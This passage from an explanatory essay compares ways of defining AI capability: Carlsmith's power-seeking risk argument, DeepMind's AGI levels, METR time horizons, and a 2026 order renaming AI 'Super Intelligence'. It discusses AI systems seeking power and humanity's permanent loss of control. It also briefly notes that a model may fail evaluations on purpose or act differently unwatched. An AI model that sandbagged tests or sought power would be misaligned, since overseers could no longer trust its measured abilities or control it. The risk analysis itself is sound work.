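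The second premise is only that the process *could* have almost any preference ordering, not that it is likely to have a harmful one. With or without the word "intelligence", anyone who wants to show that the risk is large has to say how the developers will choose or train the process's preferences, and how often they will get them wrong.

### Carlsmith's three properties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) around a list of properties instead of a general term. It concerns systems with all three of the following:

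- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

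Stockfish has at most the second property, and only within chess. Being the world's best chess player does not bring much power, and the engine does not represent power at all. Omohundro's computer plans with strategic awareness, and it also has the first property if it is good enough at hacking or persuasion. The list therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the term "powerful optimization process" did not do.

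Carlsmith's argument also has no premise that any intelligence can go with any goal. Instead, it has the premise that building such systems with safe objectives will be much harder than building unsafe ones that are still attractive to use, which he gave a probability of 40 percent. He gave 65 percent to such systems being feasible by 2070, 80 percent to strong incentives to build them, 65 percent to some of them seeking power in harmful ways, 40 percent to this leading to humanity's permanent loss of power, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the six multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

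Someone who disagrees can dispute a particular number, which is better than arguing over whether a machine is intelligent. However, two of Carlsmith's three properties, planning and strategic awareness, involve models inside the system and not only what it achieves. People can therefore disagree about whether a neural network has them, just as they disagree about whether one searches. The properties also leave out the system's objectives, which Carlsmith has to address in separate premises.

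### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach, grading systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. They wrote that a system can qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI) without thinking or understanding as people do, and without being conscious.

Morris and colleagues rated AI systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from level 1, "emerging", which is about as good as an unskilled person, through levels 2, 3 and 4, set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to level 5, "superhuman", which beats everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. They put Deep Blue at level 4 and Stockfish at level 5 among narrow systems, and the ChatGPT of 2023 at level 1 among general systems. They reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for general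 systems at level 5.

Morris and colleagues' scale gives Stockfish the top grade for performance but no grade for generality. In the old dispute about chess, people who called it brilliant and people who called it unintelligent were often judging different qualities. The scale's usefulness depends on which tasks count toward generality, and Morris and colleagues left that list for later work. The scale also ignores motives by design, so a helpful system and a treacherous one get the same grade if they can do the same things. The researchers proposed a separate scale for how much autonomy people give a system, from a tool to an independent agent, because the risks depend on that as well.

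### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in hours. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The testers time people on many tasks, record which ones the model completes, and fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 50 percent of 27-hour tasks and 90 percent of three-hour tasks. The horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours, because it may finish much faster than a person.

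Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

These numbers are much more informative than "intelligent", but it is easy to read too much into them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from a horizon of three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

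METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses differences that METR's own researchers had listed for the original tasks. All those tasks could be scored automatically, none involved interacting with other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. The November update added more open-ended tasks, with mixed results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

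Records of real work give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. That suggests a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest, though the two are not strictly comparable because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

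In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The data support the first claim for research inside AI companies, but they fit just as well with rapid progress, since OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

A time horizon is meaningful only for a specified kind of task. Stockfish's horizon might be longer than a human career for finding forced mates, but it is zero for writing software. METR's figures likewise provide little evidence about whether a model could run a company or persuade a guard to let it through, and they don't measure what a model would do with its abilities if nobody were watching.

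Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but failing doesn't prove that the system lacks the ability. The testers may have set it up badly, or it may have failed on purpose. A list of demonstrated capabilities is therefore a minimum, and arguments about risk are often about what a system might be able to do beyond that list.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The US government changed its vocabulary in the opposite direction with an executive order from President Trump dated September 29, 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives as a reason that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when the old term was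 first used. Trump also complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

The order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing statutory definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which begins with a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. Stockfish, a free chess program, fits this description because people gave it the objective of winning and its decisions influence a virtual chessboard, so it is arguably a Super Intelligence under the order.

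In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses people in virtually every field, and no such system exists yet. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, objected that applying the word to all AI exaggerates what current systems can do. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called such names "just marketing" (both are quoted in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*).

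The order also recreates the problem that Müller and Cannon complained about. If the term covers chess engines, "Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect" becomes trivially true, and "it would be out of human control" becomes plainly false of most systems the term covers. Under the order's definition, the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to pass would outlaw ordinary chess software, which is obviously not what he wants. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use the new term only for frontier models at or near the high bar the term normally implies.

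So far the practical effects have been small. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changed no statute and imposed no duties on private parties. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal departments using both terms, sometimes on the same page. The order also required the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by late November, which only Congress could adopt. If Congress adopted it, the new definition could bring some products under existing AI laws or release others from them. The choice of words would then have consequences that it has not had in the argument over chess.

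### The case for the old word

The simplest argument for keeping the word "intelligence" is that a term can be useful without being exact. *What is Intelligence?* (Muehlhauser 2013) accepts an imprecise working definition and compares it with the changing standards for what counts as a self-driving car. Engineers made progress on such cars without first agreeing on those standards. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post went further and warned that definitions can mislead researchers. If Newton had begun by defining physics as the ability to build large structures, the commenter wrote, he might have spent his life studying kinds of stone.

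The word "intelligence" also expresses a hypothesis that a list of capabilities cannot. When people call a system generally intelligent, they predict that it will do well at tasks nobody has tried it on. We constantly make this prediction about people, and it is often right. With AI it has sometimes been wrong, as when the language model that won at chess did badly at poker. But a hypothesis that can turn out wrong is still worth stating, and people who worry about untested abilities need a way to state it, which a description like "has a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks" does not give them.

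Arguments from human history need the word "intelligence" or a close synonym. MIRI argues that humans came to dominate the planet in a short time on the scale of evolution because of their intelligence, and infers that a more intelligent machine could do the same to us. "Optimization" is not a substitute for the trait that humans had and other animals lacked, since natural selection was optimizing all of them. A critic may doubt that human dominance came from individual brains rather than from language, tools and large societies, but both sides can still use the word "intelligence" when they disagree about the causes of human success.

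Finally, the replacement has connotations of its own. "Intelligent" suggests wisdom, which makes it easy to believe that a superintelligent machine would see through a silly goal. "Optimization process" suggests the relentless pursuit of a fixed target, which makes it easy to believe the opposite. Müller and Cannon complain that AI theory usually treats a system's objectives as given and unchanging, and the newer term implies the same assumption. Anyone who adopts it to avoid assuming that the orthogonality thesis is false may end up assuming that it is true.
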